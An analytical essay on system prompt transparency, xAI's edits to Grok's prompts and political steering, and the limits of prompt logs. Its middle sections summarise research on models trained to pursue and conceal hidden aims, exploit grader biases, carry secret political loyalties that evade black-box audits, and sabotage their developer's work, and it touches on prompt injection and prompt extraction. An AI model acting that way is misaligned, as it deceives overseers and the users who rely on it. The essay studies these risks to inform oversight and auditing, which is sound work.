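Companies usually defend keeping system prompts secret on grounds of security and competition. Neumann and colleagues write that secrecy can make prompt injection harder, stop users from finding and evading safety rules, keep those rules consistent, and protect methods that competitors might copy. In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that the assistant will read. Some companies also teach others to keep prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues cite Microsoft training material in which the assistant must treat its rules as "confidential and permanent".

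Leaks weaken the security argument for keeping prompts secret. Patsakis and colleagues found at least one defense against manipulation in the prompts of 35 of the 62 companies, but most of those 35 relied only on an order not to reveal the prompt. Prompts from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all include such an order. Because the researchers read these orders in leaked prompts, they conclude that non-disclosure isn't an effective barrier. A determined attacker can read a leaked copy, whereas an ordinary user who wonders why ChatGPT gave a certain answer is unlikely to look for one. Secrecy still offers some protection, because the attacker can't be sure the copy is current.

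Anthropic's practice also counts against the fear that users will evade rules they can read. It has published its prompts, including safety rules, for more than two years, so it evidently thinks the risk is acceptable, at least for the parts it publishes.

Companies do copy competitors' prompts. About half of the five-word sequences in the prompt of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appear in the prompt of Cline, another coding assistant. Both assistants introduce themselves with the same sentence, apart from the name. The prompts of Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and a similar product from the search company Perplexity share 40% of these sequences, though Patsakis and colleagues can't tell whether one borrowed from the other or both followed a common convention.

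This kind of text is mostly about how to use tools, and a company can withhold it while publishing its instructions on politics and other contested subjects. Anthropic does roughly this. But the company alone decides which text counts as engineering. The search tool's description could contain an order to distrust certain sources, and outsiders would have only the company's word that it doesn't.

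Publication also exposes a company to criticism, as the comments on Anthropic's lyrics rule show. That may be another reason some companies don't publish their prompts, though companies don't tend to cite it.

### What users say they want

Neumann, Pi and Singh presented their survey of 109 people at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. They explained system prompts with real examples from Anthropic and xAI, then asked what participants would want to know. About 68% definitely wanted some transparency, another 21% said it depended on the situation, and the remaining 11% did not want any. People who said it depended often mentioned legal, medical or financial advice, or wanted an explanation when an assistant refused an innocent request.

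Biased worldviews worried participants most, receiving an average of 16.4 of the 100 points each person divided among ten possible risks of system prompts. One participant feared that companies would "manipulate the AI to give answers that would benefit the companies".

Respondents disagreed on how companies should disclose their prompts. The full text was the most popular format, at 27%, followed by a summary of the whole prompt, at 23%. For the settings page, 47% of choices were for the full text, but for the start of a new chat, 39% were for a summary. Most respondents also wanted some influence over the prompt (79%), though only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions.

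When Neumann and colleagues listed general objections to open prompts, 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid concern, 57% accepted misuse and 40% accepted political weaponization. Participants were least likely to accept brand protection and legal liability. Yet 89% wanted some transparency, so many of them must have accepted an objection without thinking it justified secrecy.

These answers come from a small group that used AI often, and telling a researcher you would like to see a prompt takes little effort. Far fewer people would read 3,000 words of instructions, let alone 20,000. But publication can protect people who never read the prompt, as long as somebody does. Willison, in his comparisons, and the reporters who followed Grok's edits in July 2025 read prompts on other people's behalf.

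About 55% of the participants wanted to be told about the prompt when the system updates, and a pop-up notice was a popular format. xAI's repository and Anthropic's web pages don't notify users, who have to check for changes themselves. Someone in the middle of a chat has no reason to suspect that anything has changed.

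## If the published prompt is accurate, does it explain how the assistant behaves?

Even if a company published its whole deployed prompt and announced every change to it, users still might not know why the assistant answers as it does. A published prompt can differ from the deployed one, and even an accurate one may not explain the assistant's behavior. Grok had both problems within a week in July 2025. When it praised Hitler on 8 July, it was running, by xAI's account, on lines missing from the published prompts. By 11 July, users had noticed that Grok 4, which xAI had introduced two days earlier, was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered political questions, and this time the prompt seems to have had no hidden line.

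### Grok's searches for Musk's views

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and its visible reasoning included "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The two users got opposite answers, presumably under the same prompt.

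Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views on other contested subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration. Grok did not search for his views on the best type of mango.

Grok readily repeated its system prompt to Willison, who also asked for the instructions for its search tool. Neither text mentioned Musk. The prompt instructed Grok to find sources that represent all parties on controversial questions, so a reader would have expected almost the opposite of what Grok did.

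Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because the prompt identified it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and the model had learned that Musk owns xAI. The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and gave a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides, instead of the single word he had requested.

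xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company had an interest in denying that it had told Grok to consult its owner, and an extracted prompt can miss lines. But if there had been such an instruction, xAI could simply have deleted it. Instead it added a line telling Grok to answer from its own analysis and not from Musk's stated beliefs. Two days earlier, The Decoder had found a developer's note in the prompt that said "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". All this points to the weights, though not to anything in particular that xAI did in training. At the time, xAI had published no system card for Grok 4, the document in which developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

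xAI kept the added line but changed its wording. By 17 November 2025, the published prompts told Grok not to base answers on "any beliefs stated in past Grok posts or by Elon Musk or xAI". Within days, the bot on X was insisting that Musk was fitter than LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found nothing in the published prompts that clearly explained this. Some of the questions were obviously bait, but Grok's private chatbot conceded that James had the better physique, so something about the version on X was different. The line would not have prevented the flattery anyway, because it stops Grok from borrowing Musk's opinions and doesn't cover praise of him.

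Copies of the Grok 4.2 prompt that users extracted contain a narrower version of the rule. It tells Grok not to search for Musk's beliefs when someone asks for its opinion "on a politically contentious topic that does not require search", so it's unclear whether the rule covers topics that do. If the copies are genuine, either xAI thought the newer model still needed the reminder or nobody had removed it. The line doesn't show whether Grok still tends to side with its owner.

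### What a prompt log can't show

A log of prompt changes, however complete, leaves out several other ways to change an assistant's answers.

New training data is the most obvious way to steer an assistant without changing its prompt. A company could train a model on thousands of articles that favor one side of a dispute, and the prompt would stay the same. The prompt also doesn't show reward signals, the scores that steer a model toward some answers and away from others during training. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. If a company told its graders to mark down criticism of one politician, this would change the model's weights, and the instruction would be in a document that users never see.

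A new model version brings all such changes at once. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 after training it with Cursor, a coding company it had acquired. Musk called the model "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Someone with the exact prompts of the old and new models could not check his claim by reading them.

Search can change an assistant's answers even within a single model version, because a company can change which sources its search tool finds or ranks first. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots answered 89% to 97% of multiple-choice questions correctly with web search on and 51% to 61% with it off. Failures to find the right source caused more than 70% of all errors, and chatbots that found it almost always answered correctly. The chatbots also used noticeably different sources for the same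 events, which users had no way of seeing. The test used factual questions about BBC stories, so it doesn't measure political slant, but an assistant that depends this heavily on its sources would be easy to steer by choosing them.

Routing some questions to a different model would not show up in the log either, since no instruction has changed.

### Planting an aim in training

A deliberate change to the weights can be hard to find even for people looking for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B, using a simpler method for part of it, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

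Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers in training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that include film recommendations, reminders to vote or chocolate in recipes. Next they trained the model to prefer answers that exploited most of these biases. The model also exploited the biases left out of this step, so it seems to have learned a general aim of pleasing its graders. Finally they trained it to conceal this aim. Before this last step, an automated questioner could get the model to talk about the biases. Afterward, the questioner almost never could, even when it already knew the model's aim.

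Three of the four human teams in the original experiment found the aim. Anthropic then gave the same puzzle to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyze its training data and inspect its internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals were key, and outsiders have neither for a commercial assistant such as Grok or ChatGPT.

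A later experiment is closer to the case of a company that publishes an accurate prompt. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and skepticism toward specific laws on AI. During the tests, the system prompt said only that the model was PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, a fictitious company, so reading it would have revealed nothing about the hidden behavior.

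An AI investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. In 35.5% of runs, one of the guesses was right. The most useful extra tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, raised the figure to 58%, but consumer apps don't normally allow this. For the models the researchers had made hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

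These numbers don't transfer directly to a real assistant. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. But *AuditBench* notes that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favor one politician in certain conversations. Testers who could only query the models detected nothing until they knew which politician to ask about.

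Training can also make a model keep following an instruction after it is removed from the prompt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell a version of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, then trained the model on its answers without the instruction. The resulting models sometimes sabotaged Anthropic's work even when the prompt didn't tell them to. A company could do the same with a political instruction, and the steering would continue even if the prompt it later published was complete and accurate.

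Treutlein and colleagues built these models to test the audit that Anthropic runs on new models before release. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations across five models, three of them saboteurs and two harmless. A researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and scores clearly flagged only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was averaged out over thousands of conversations. The test was fairly easy in one respect, since the researchers had not trained the models to hide what they were doing.

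### A log of every behavior change

It follows that change control over prompts alone leaves a company's other routes unguarded. A two-person rule on the prompt file would not stop one engineer from adding slanted examples to a training set. To cover everything that can shift an assistant's answers, a log would need entries for at least these parts of the service:

| Part of the service | What an entry would record |
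|---|---|
| Deployed prompt | The full text, including tool descriptions and anything that code adds |
| Weights | A fingerprint of each model in use and the dates when it answered users |
| Training data | Which sets staff added or removed, where they came from and how they were made |
| Reward signals | What earns a high score, and the instructions to human and AI graders |
| Search | Changes to ranking, and any sources blocked or promoted |
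| Routing | Which requests go to which model |
| Filters | Rules that block or rewrite answers |

Each entry would also need an author, an approver and the results of asking a fixed set of contested questions before and after the change. The test results may be the most useful part, because a reviewer can read a new line in a prompt in seconds, but nobody can read a training set of millions of documents, and an entry such as "updated data mix" explains little. AI reviewers can help. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a model that read random samples of the training data flagged planted examples, though the researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise them.

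Companies would not want to publish all of this, because training data and reward signals are among their most valuable secrets. A company could keep the detailed log private, let auditors inspect it, and publish the dates and test results.

There is little public sign that developers reviewed or logged training changes in this way in 2026. They must keep some internal records to train models, but they rarely describe who approves a new data set or reward signal. The most relevant published plans are in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which includes the goal of preventing "sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. Blockchain News, a much weaker source, reports that the roadmap also calls for comprehensive records of all critical AI development activities, which AI would search for insider threats. Such records would make it harder for one employee to alter a model's training in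 secret. As described, however, they would serve the company's own security and would not tell the public how the model had changed. Audits before release are another safeguard, but they examine the finished model rather than each change that went into it.

General safety policies don't address this problem. xAI is one of twelve developers that had published such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Training that made an assistant favor one party would not cross such a threshold.

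### Why prompts are still worth watching

Prompts remain the fastest and easiest way to steer an assistant, so reviewing and publishing them still closes that route. Retraining is slower and harder to hide from colleagues, who may notice the new data, the computing time or the release. *AuditBench* used 6,000 conversations or 40,000 generated documents to plant each behavior. An AI company could easily produce that much data, but an employee acting alone could hardly get it into a live model overnight.

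xAI's own conduct shows the difference in speed. It changed the prompt within days of the reports about Musk's posts, while the fix to the model was still in the works. And when xAI explained Grok's political failures in February, May and July 2025, it blamed instruction text each time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since crude instructions produce strange answers that users notice, while a mild slant in the weights might never come to light.

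A readable prompt also helps outsiders find the cause of a problem. Because Grok would repeat its instructions, Willison could check them for Musk's name. He found nothing and looked for another explanation, and four days later xAI gave nearly the same explanation as his. Someone who noticed similar behavior in ChatGPT would have no official prompt to check, and could not easily tell whether it came from a hidden instruction or from training.

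## Do these safeguards restrain the owner?

Change control enforces a company's decisions about its assistant, and at xAI Elon Musk makes the final decisions. A company could therefore follow its procedure perfectly and still give its assistant whatever political instructions the owner prefers.

The safeguards can still matter to an owner, because they affect how many people must know about an order and whether outsiders see the result.

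### Who can get past which safeguard

The table below covers five kinds of people who might want to add a slanted line to the deployed prompt. An executive with release rights can make a change live alone. An owner who gives the order openly sends the line through the normal process and lets the company publish it. An owner who gives the order secretly has a few trusted staff add the line and keep it out of the published prompt.

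| Who wants the line | Code review | Two-person rule | Internal change log | Published prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone engineer | Usually stops it, unless the reviewer misses the line or the engineer ignores the policy | Stops it on every route the rule covers | Identifies the engineer afterwards | Reveals it, unless the line is in unpublished text |
| Two colluding staff | Fails, because one approves the other's edit | Fails, because they supply both approvals | Identifies both, unless one of them can alter the log | Reveals it, unless they hide it in unpublished text |
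| Executive with release rights | Weak, because the executive can declare an emergency | Works only if the executive can't switch it off | Identifies the executive, but a subordinate has to raise the matter | Reveals it, unless the executive also decides what to publish |
| Owner ordering openly | Fails, because reviewers apply the owner's rules | Fails, because two employees will follow the order | Records the edit, but the owner controls the log | Reveals it without stopping it |
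| Owner ordering in secret | Fails, because the owner can choose the reviewer | Doesn't stop it, but at least two people must know | Fails if the owner has staff omit or delete the entry | Fails, because the owner decides what to publish |

The safeguards are strongest in the top row, where the February and May edits belong according to xAI's account. They weaken further down the table as the person gains power over the safeguards.

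The two-person rule also helps against a secret order, because it forces the owner to involve more people, any of whom could refuse or talk. Staff do sometimes overrule the people formally in charge. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. But that was a public fight over who ran the company, and one sentence in the text that comes with search results is unlikely to provoke a similar revolt.

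Publication is the only safeguard in the table that affects an owner who openly orders a change. The best test of its effect is xAI's record for the summer of 2025, when the company was publishing Grok's prompts and Musk was complaining about Grok's politics.

### What the New York Times found

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, September 2025) remains the most thorough outside test of how xAI's prompt edits affected Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its developer interface, adding the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. This replay test let them compare versions of Grok that no longer existed on X. They analyzed thousands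 of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the Times article quoted by FlowingData, a blog about data and charts.

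So of the 41 answers, at least 21 moved right, about 14 moved left and a few did not change. These counts alone are weak evidence of a push to the right. If 35 answers each moved in a random direction, a split of 21 to 14 or wider would happen about three times in ten. The pattern by subject is stronger evidence, since economic answers mostly moved one way and social answers the other. The content of some answers also changed in a way that fits the edits.

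Two of the Times's examples show the change. The Times asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it said that data suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents. In the other example, Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

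The Times also put the questions to the business version of Grok, which doesn't include xAI's editorial instructions and which the paper called "Unprompted Grok". That version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices.

The prompt caused the slant, but xAI probably did not intend all of its effects. Musk regularly calls Grok too "woke", so he presumably did not want a third of its answers to move left. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Musk wants to control Grok, yet Grok criticizes him and his positions every day. In the summer of 2025, the model's training may have restrained Musk more than any procedure at xAI did.

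The choice of baseline also affects the result. The Times noted that studies find most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, lean left, so a model that resembles them may not be neutral. Musk could fairly say that some of the movement corrected an existing lean. That defense is weaker for the question about violence, because Grok's earlier statement that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly" agreed with multiple studies, according to The Decoder.

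A baseline that the owner has approved can hide the owner's own steering. Kröger and Barkett, who developed a method of detecting ideological steering from a model's answers, used Grok 4's published prompt as the neutral reference in one experiment. Such a test can detect a slant added later, but it will miss any slant already in the published prompt. The Times avoided this problem by also running Grok without a prompt.

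The replays could use only the prompts that outsiders had. The lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of 8 July were missing from its repository, so the analysis probably understates how far the live bot went that day. The replays also sometimes failed to match the live answers. Replayed with the May prompt, Grok dodged the question about violence, but in June the live bot gave the answer about right-wing violence that angered Musk. The question may have been worded differently, or the live bot may have searched the web. The results are therefore better evidence of which way each edit pushed Grok than of what users on X read.

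### Musk's complaints and the published edits

Musk publicly denounced that June answer, writing "Major fail, as this is objectively false" and adding that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Gold points out in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security. Within three days Musk promised a major update and asked X users for "divisive facts" to help train Grok.

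GitHub records each change to a repository as a dated commit. Neumann and colleagues reprint excerpts from three commits to the prompt of xAI's "Ask Grok" function. The table shows them alongside Musk's public statements. Information about the edit of 6 or 7 July comes from press reports.

| 2025 | Musk in public | Published prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 17–21 June | Complains about the answer on violence and promises an update | No edit reported |
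| 4 July | Says xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" | No edit reported |
| 6 or 7 July | | Adds lines telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims |
| 9 July | Says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Deletes the line on politically incorrect claims |
| 10 July | Calls another answer "idiotic" and promises a fix by morning | No edit among the excerpts |
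| 12 July | Says he spent several hours on the system prompt | Lets Grok be politically incorrect if its answer is "well substantiated", and tells it not to fear "fair and rational criticisms" |
| 15 July | | Deletes a line on dry humor and vulgarity, and adds one telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI |

Some press accounts give different dates from the commits. Michigan Public reported that xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday 8 July, while the commit is dated 9 July. Time zones may explain the difference, since evening in California is already the next day in Europe. The Decoder reported that xAI restored the permission to be politically incorrect on 15 July, but the commits show that it was back on 12 July. By the commit dates, the permission was missing from this prompt for about three days.

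The commits are consistent with the swing that heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports from the Times analysis. Grok's answers moved significantly to the left just after the antisemitic posts, and xAI reversed this within days. When xAI apologized for Grok's extremism, it also approved a new prompt with a similar political tendency. The Decoder reported at the time that the prompt told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and always to assume bias in the media and on X.

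As far as anyone knows, these edits were authorized. xAI published them and blamed nobody. The edits either passed whatever checks the company had added after May or weren't subject to them.

### What the timing doesn't prove

The dates in the table are poor evidence that Musk ordered the edits. xAI edited this prompt about every three days, so any complaint he made between 6 and 15 July would have come within three days of the next edit. The direction of the edits was also older than his complaint about "legacy media". In May, xAI's published prompt already included an instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) treats the July wording as a more aggressive version of that instruction and finds it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

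People made a similar inference about the "white genocide" edit. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* says many suspected Musk because the change was made at 3:15 a.m. The time of an edit can't show who was responsible for it. Even an edit that matches the owner's wishes may come from staff who want to please him, and outsiders can't tell whether he ordered it.

The most quoted example is also ambiguous. On 10 July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation", according to Latin Times. Musk apologized for "this idiotic response" and wrote, "Will fix in the morning." By the next morning the answer was low fertility rates. The Daily Beast notes that Musk had earlier named falling birthrates among the biggest threats to the West, along with empathy and Democratic state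 judges.

None of the excerpted commits dates from that night. Neumann and colleagues didn't print the full list, so xAI may have published an edit that they left out. It may also have changed text that it never published. It is also possible that xAI made no edit. Users found that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's posts that week before answering questions of opinion, so it could have found the public post in which he called one answer idiotic.

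On 12 July, the date of the commit that restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect, Musk posted that he had spent several hours on the system prompt. He did not say which lines he had written or whether anyone had reviewed them. But by his own account he took part in editing Grok's instructions, and the promises xAI made in May did not prevent it.

According to eWeek, a July update instructed Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts on X. None of the published excerpts contain this instruction, and the line of 15 July contains the opposite one. In its note of 13 July, xAI wrote that leaning on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" (The Decoder, 2025). An owner who wanted only to spread his own opinions would not have approved that note. Musk may have wanted Grok to reach his conclusions by itself, but that is speculation.

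### Evidence from after the prompts stopped

xAI apparently stopped updating its repository in November 2025, so outsiders have since had only Grok's answers as evidence. Those answers are slanted, but it is hard to connect the slant to the owner.

In October 2026 the design studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, published a study of nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. The researchers asked two models whom to vote for and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

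Grok's figure does not by itself show that its owner steered it. GPT's figure is lopsided toward Democrats, yet OpenAI's owner is not known for pressing the company to favor them. Training data and the sources a model finds can also produce a lopsided result. Grok's answers often drew on conservative sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of them and the site of the campaign group Turning Point Action in 23%. When the researchers switched off web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Someone at SpaceXAI may have tuned the search this way, or the search may favor such pages without any tuning.

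The study used the models' developer interfaces, and OpenAI objected that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The result for Grok is interesting because in 2025 the Times found Grok much more neutral when it was used through its developer interface without xAI's instructions. The questions were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but publishing the prompt would not reveal a lean that appears without it. Begeek also reports that the researchers found additional, invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests. If that is right, Grok may no longer be entirely unprompted through the developer interface, and an auditor could not safely use it as the Times did.

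Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked more directly for the owner's interests by comparing biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. Posztos found that the politicians' ideology, not favoritism toward Republicans, explains this difference. The more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies were further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and the most conservative ones' were further right.

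Posztos then checked the biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political committee, America PAC, had spent money, and found no extra bias. This kind of test could catch an owner using a product to serve his own interests. But it covers one sort of interest in one product, so it is little evidence of, for example, how Grok describes Musk's companies.

Comparing Grok's releases doesn't reveal anyone's intentions either. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with questions about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in 8% or fewer of its first answers. Grok 4.3 took one in its first answer to 34% of strongly liberal users, and it was also more likely than Grok 3 to take one with conservatives. According to the audit, outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of training. Nobody can query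 Grok 3 any more, so the comparison can't be repeated. Replaying old prompts has the same weakness, because a company can retire the model as well as stop publishing its prompts.

### Is it enough for an owner to steer in the open?

One view is that publishing the instructions is enough. An owner has a right to decide what a product says, and if the instructions are public, the steering isn't covert. Newspapers also have owners, and many have an editorial line that readers know and can take into account. People who dislike an assistant's steering can use another assistant.

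The events of July 2025 support this view to some extent. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, read the new lines and explained to Fortune why Grok had started to say that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". The article appeared within two days of the edit. People left sarcastic comments on the commits, and eWeek quotes one predicting that future research papers would cite them. The Times could replay the prompts only because they were published. Publication may even reduce an owner's influence. Platformer quotes the writer Max Read, who argued after the May incident that Musk's efforts might work against him because they encourage "a political, rather than a mystical, understanding of artificial intelligence".

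The objection is that publishing a prompt still leaves any slant in it hidden from most of the people it reaches. In October 2025, about 3,600 GitHub users had bookmarked xAI's prompt repository, while Grok answers in public on X, often about politics. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyzed 169,137 requests to the bot, along with its replies, and found that 76.8% of the users had prompted it only once and 1.46% five times or more. Someone who asks a single question in the middle of an argument is unlikely to look up the bot's instructions first, and people who only read the reply have even less reason to.

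The newspaper comparison also fails on an important point. A conservative newspaper doesn't usually claim to have no politics, but xAI says that Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking". The published Grok 4 prompt also instructed the model to pursue a "non-partisan viewpoint" when a user pressed for a partisan answer. A user who believes the advertising will take Grok's answer on taxes as neutral.

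Even a careful reader of the prompt would have learned less than they might think. The line about politically incorrect claims doesn't say which claims, and the Times had to collect thousands of answers to find that it coincided with a shift to the right on economics and to the left on abortion. To be open about its steering, a company would have to publish such results along with the prompt and tell users in the chat that the assistant has a point of view. xAI did neither. The objection is therefore stronger than the defense, at least for a product sold as neutral. xAI's safeguards in 2025 let experts discover its owner's steering, which is useful, but most users could not have known about it.

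### The precedent of X's ranking code

Something similar had happened at Musk's social network two years earlier. In February 2023, Platformer reported that Twitter, as X was then called, had started boosting Musk's posts. His post about the Super Bowl had received far fewer views than President Biden's, and he demanded that engineers fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it. They changed the code so that his posts skipped the filters that decide what each user sees, and multiplied their ranking score by 1,000. Many users then found their feeds full of his posts.

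In the table above, this case is an owner giving an order and staff carrying it out. A two-person rule would have made no difference, since dozens of people took part. Outsiders found out because employees talked to reporters and the effect was too crude to miss.

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of its ranking code on GitHub. Readers soon found a label marking posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, next to labels for Democrats and Republicans. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics. Musk said he hadn't known about them, and engineers quickly removed them from the code.

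The release had some effect, since the company removed something embarrassing as soon as people saw it. But readers cared about whether Musk's posts still got a boost, and the release did not settle that. The company had left out its trained models and the data behind them, so outsiders could not calculate how high a given post would rank. X seldom updated the public copy over the next two years. Grok's prompts later followed much the same course, with a partial release after a scandal, some useful discoveries by outsiders and then a public copy that fell out of date.

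### Promises that bind the company itself

An owner can also try to limit what the company may do, even on the owner's own orders. Such a commitment is a stronger safeguard if the owner can't quietly drop it.

In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI pledges not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages. Unlike xAI's promises of May 2025, this pledge covers authorized edits. OpenAI also says it will be open about significant adaptations of the model's behavior, such as those made through system messages or because of local law. It keeps dated versions of the document, so outsiders would notice if it deleted the pledge, but they would not notice a violation because OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompt.

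Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It distinguishes between decisions made through Anthropic's official processes and those made by a group inside the company that bypasses them. Claude does not have to obey such a group. This is close to the difference between authorized and unauthorized edits, and Anthropic does not assume that authorized edits are always safe. The company says it has internal mechanisms meant to stop its official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it wants to strengthen them so that outsiders can trust them more easily. The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and not to favor the company's interests when it informs or advises people.

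These statements are unusually direct for a company describing itself, but the constitution doesn't explain how the mechanisms work or who can overrule them. A mild slant on taxes or immigration would also fall well short of an illegitimate seizure of power, so Claude's general rules on honesty and political balance would have to cover it.

An owner can't rely on a quick prompt edit to break a rule trained into a model, as they could with a written policy, because the model may resist. The owner would need to find wording that gets around the rule or retrain the model, which is slower. Instructions still outweigh training in many cases, though, as the changes in Grok's answers showed.

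Research on secretly loyal AI deals with a more extreme version of this problem, in which a company's leaders train a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought treat the heads of AI companies as a possible source of the threat. Their proposals include clear rules on what AI systems may help with, audits for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with a model. The experiments with planted political loyalties showed that such audits are hard, and a company that hires its own auditor can also fire it.

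The table shows who could withdraw each commitment and whether outsiders would find out.

| Commitment | Who could revoke it | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| xAI publishes every change to Grok's prompt | Musk | Only that the repository had stopped changing |
| OpenAI doesn't use system messages to compromise objectivity | OpenAI's management, under a board that its nonprofit foundation appoints | A change to the written promise, but not a breach of it |
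| Anthropic limits its own official channels | Anthropic, through those same channels | A change to the constitution, but not to the internal mechanisms |
| Auditors look for hidden loyalties (proposed) | The company, if the audits are voluntary | The end of the audits, if the auditor is free to speak |

Each company can withdraw its own promise, though ownership makes some difference to how easily. Musk controls xAI, so he can do so alone. OpenAI's foundation can replace the company's directors, and Anthropic created a trust that can choose most of its board and whose members hold no stake in the company. If a chief executive at either company wanted a political line in the prompt, the board would have the authority to object, provided it found out.

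## Who outside the company can enforce the promise?

Musk can withdraw xAI's promises whenever he likes, so only outsiders could make the company keep them. Legislators, government buyers, regulators, courts, former employees and independent auditors have all taken some interest in how AI companies instruct their assistants, but few of them can demand to see a prompt, and fewer can punish a company that refuses.

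### Congress asked and got no answer

The letter of 21 July 2025 is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether xAI kept its promise of stricter review. Fourteen senators and two representatives signed it, including two Republicans. They asked which checks xAI had adopted since May, what tests it runs before it updates Grok, and whether it had followed a different process for the updates of 14 May and 4 July (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2025).

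In the letter, they did not ask who had approved the edits or whether the new checks applied to Musk, and they did not request any prompts or change logs. Even a complete answer would have described xAI's procedure but not Musk's part in it.

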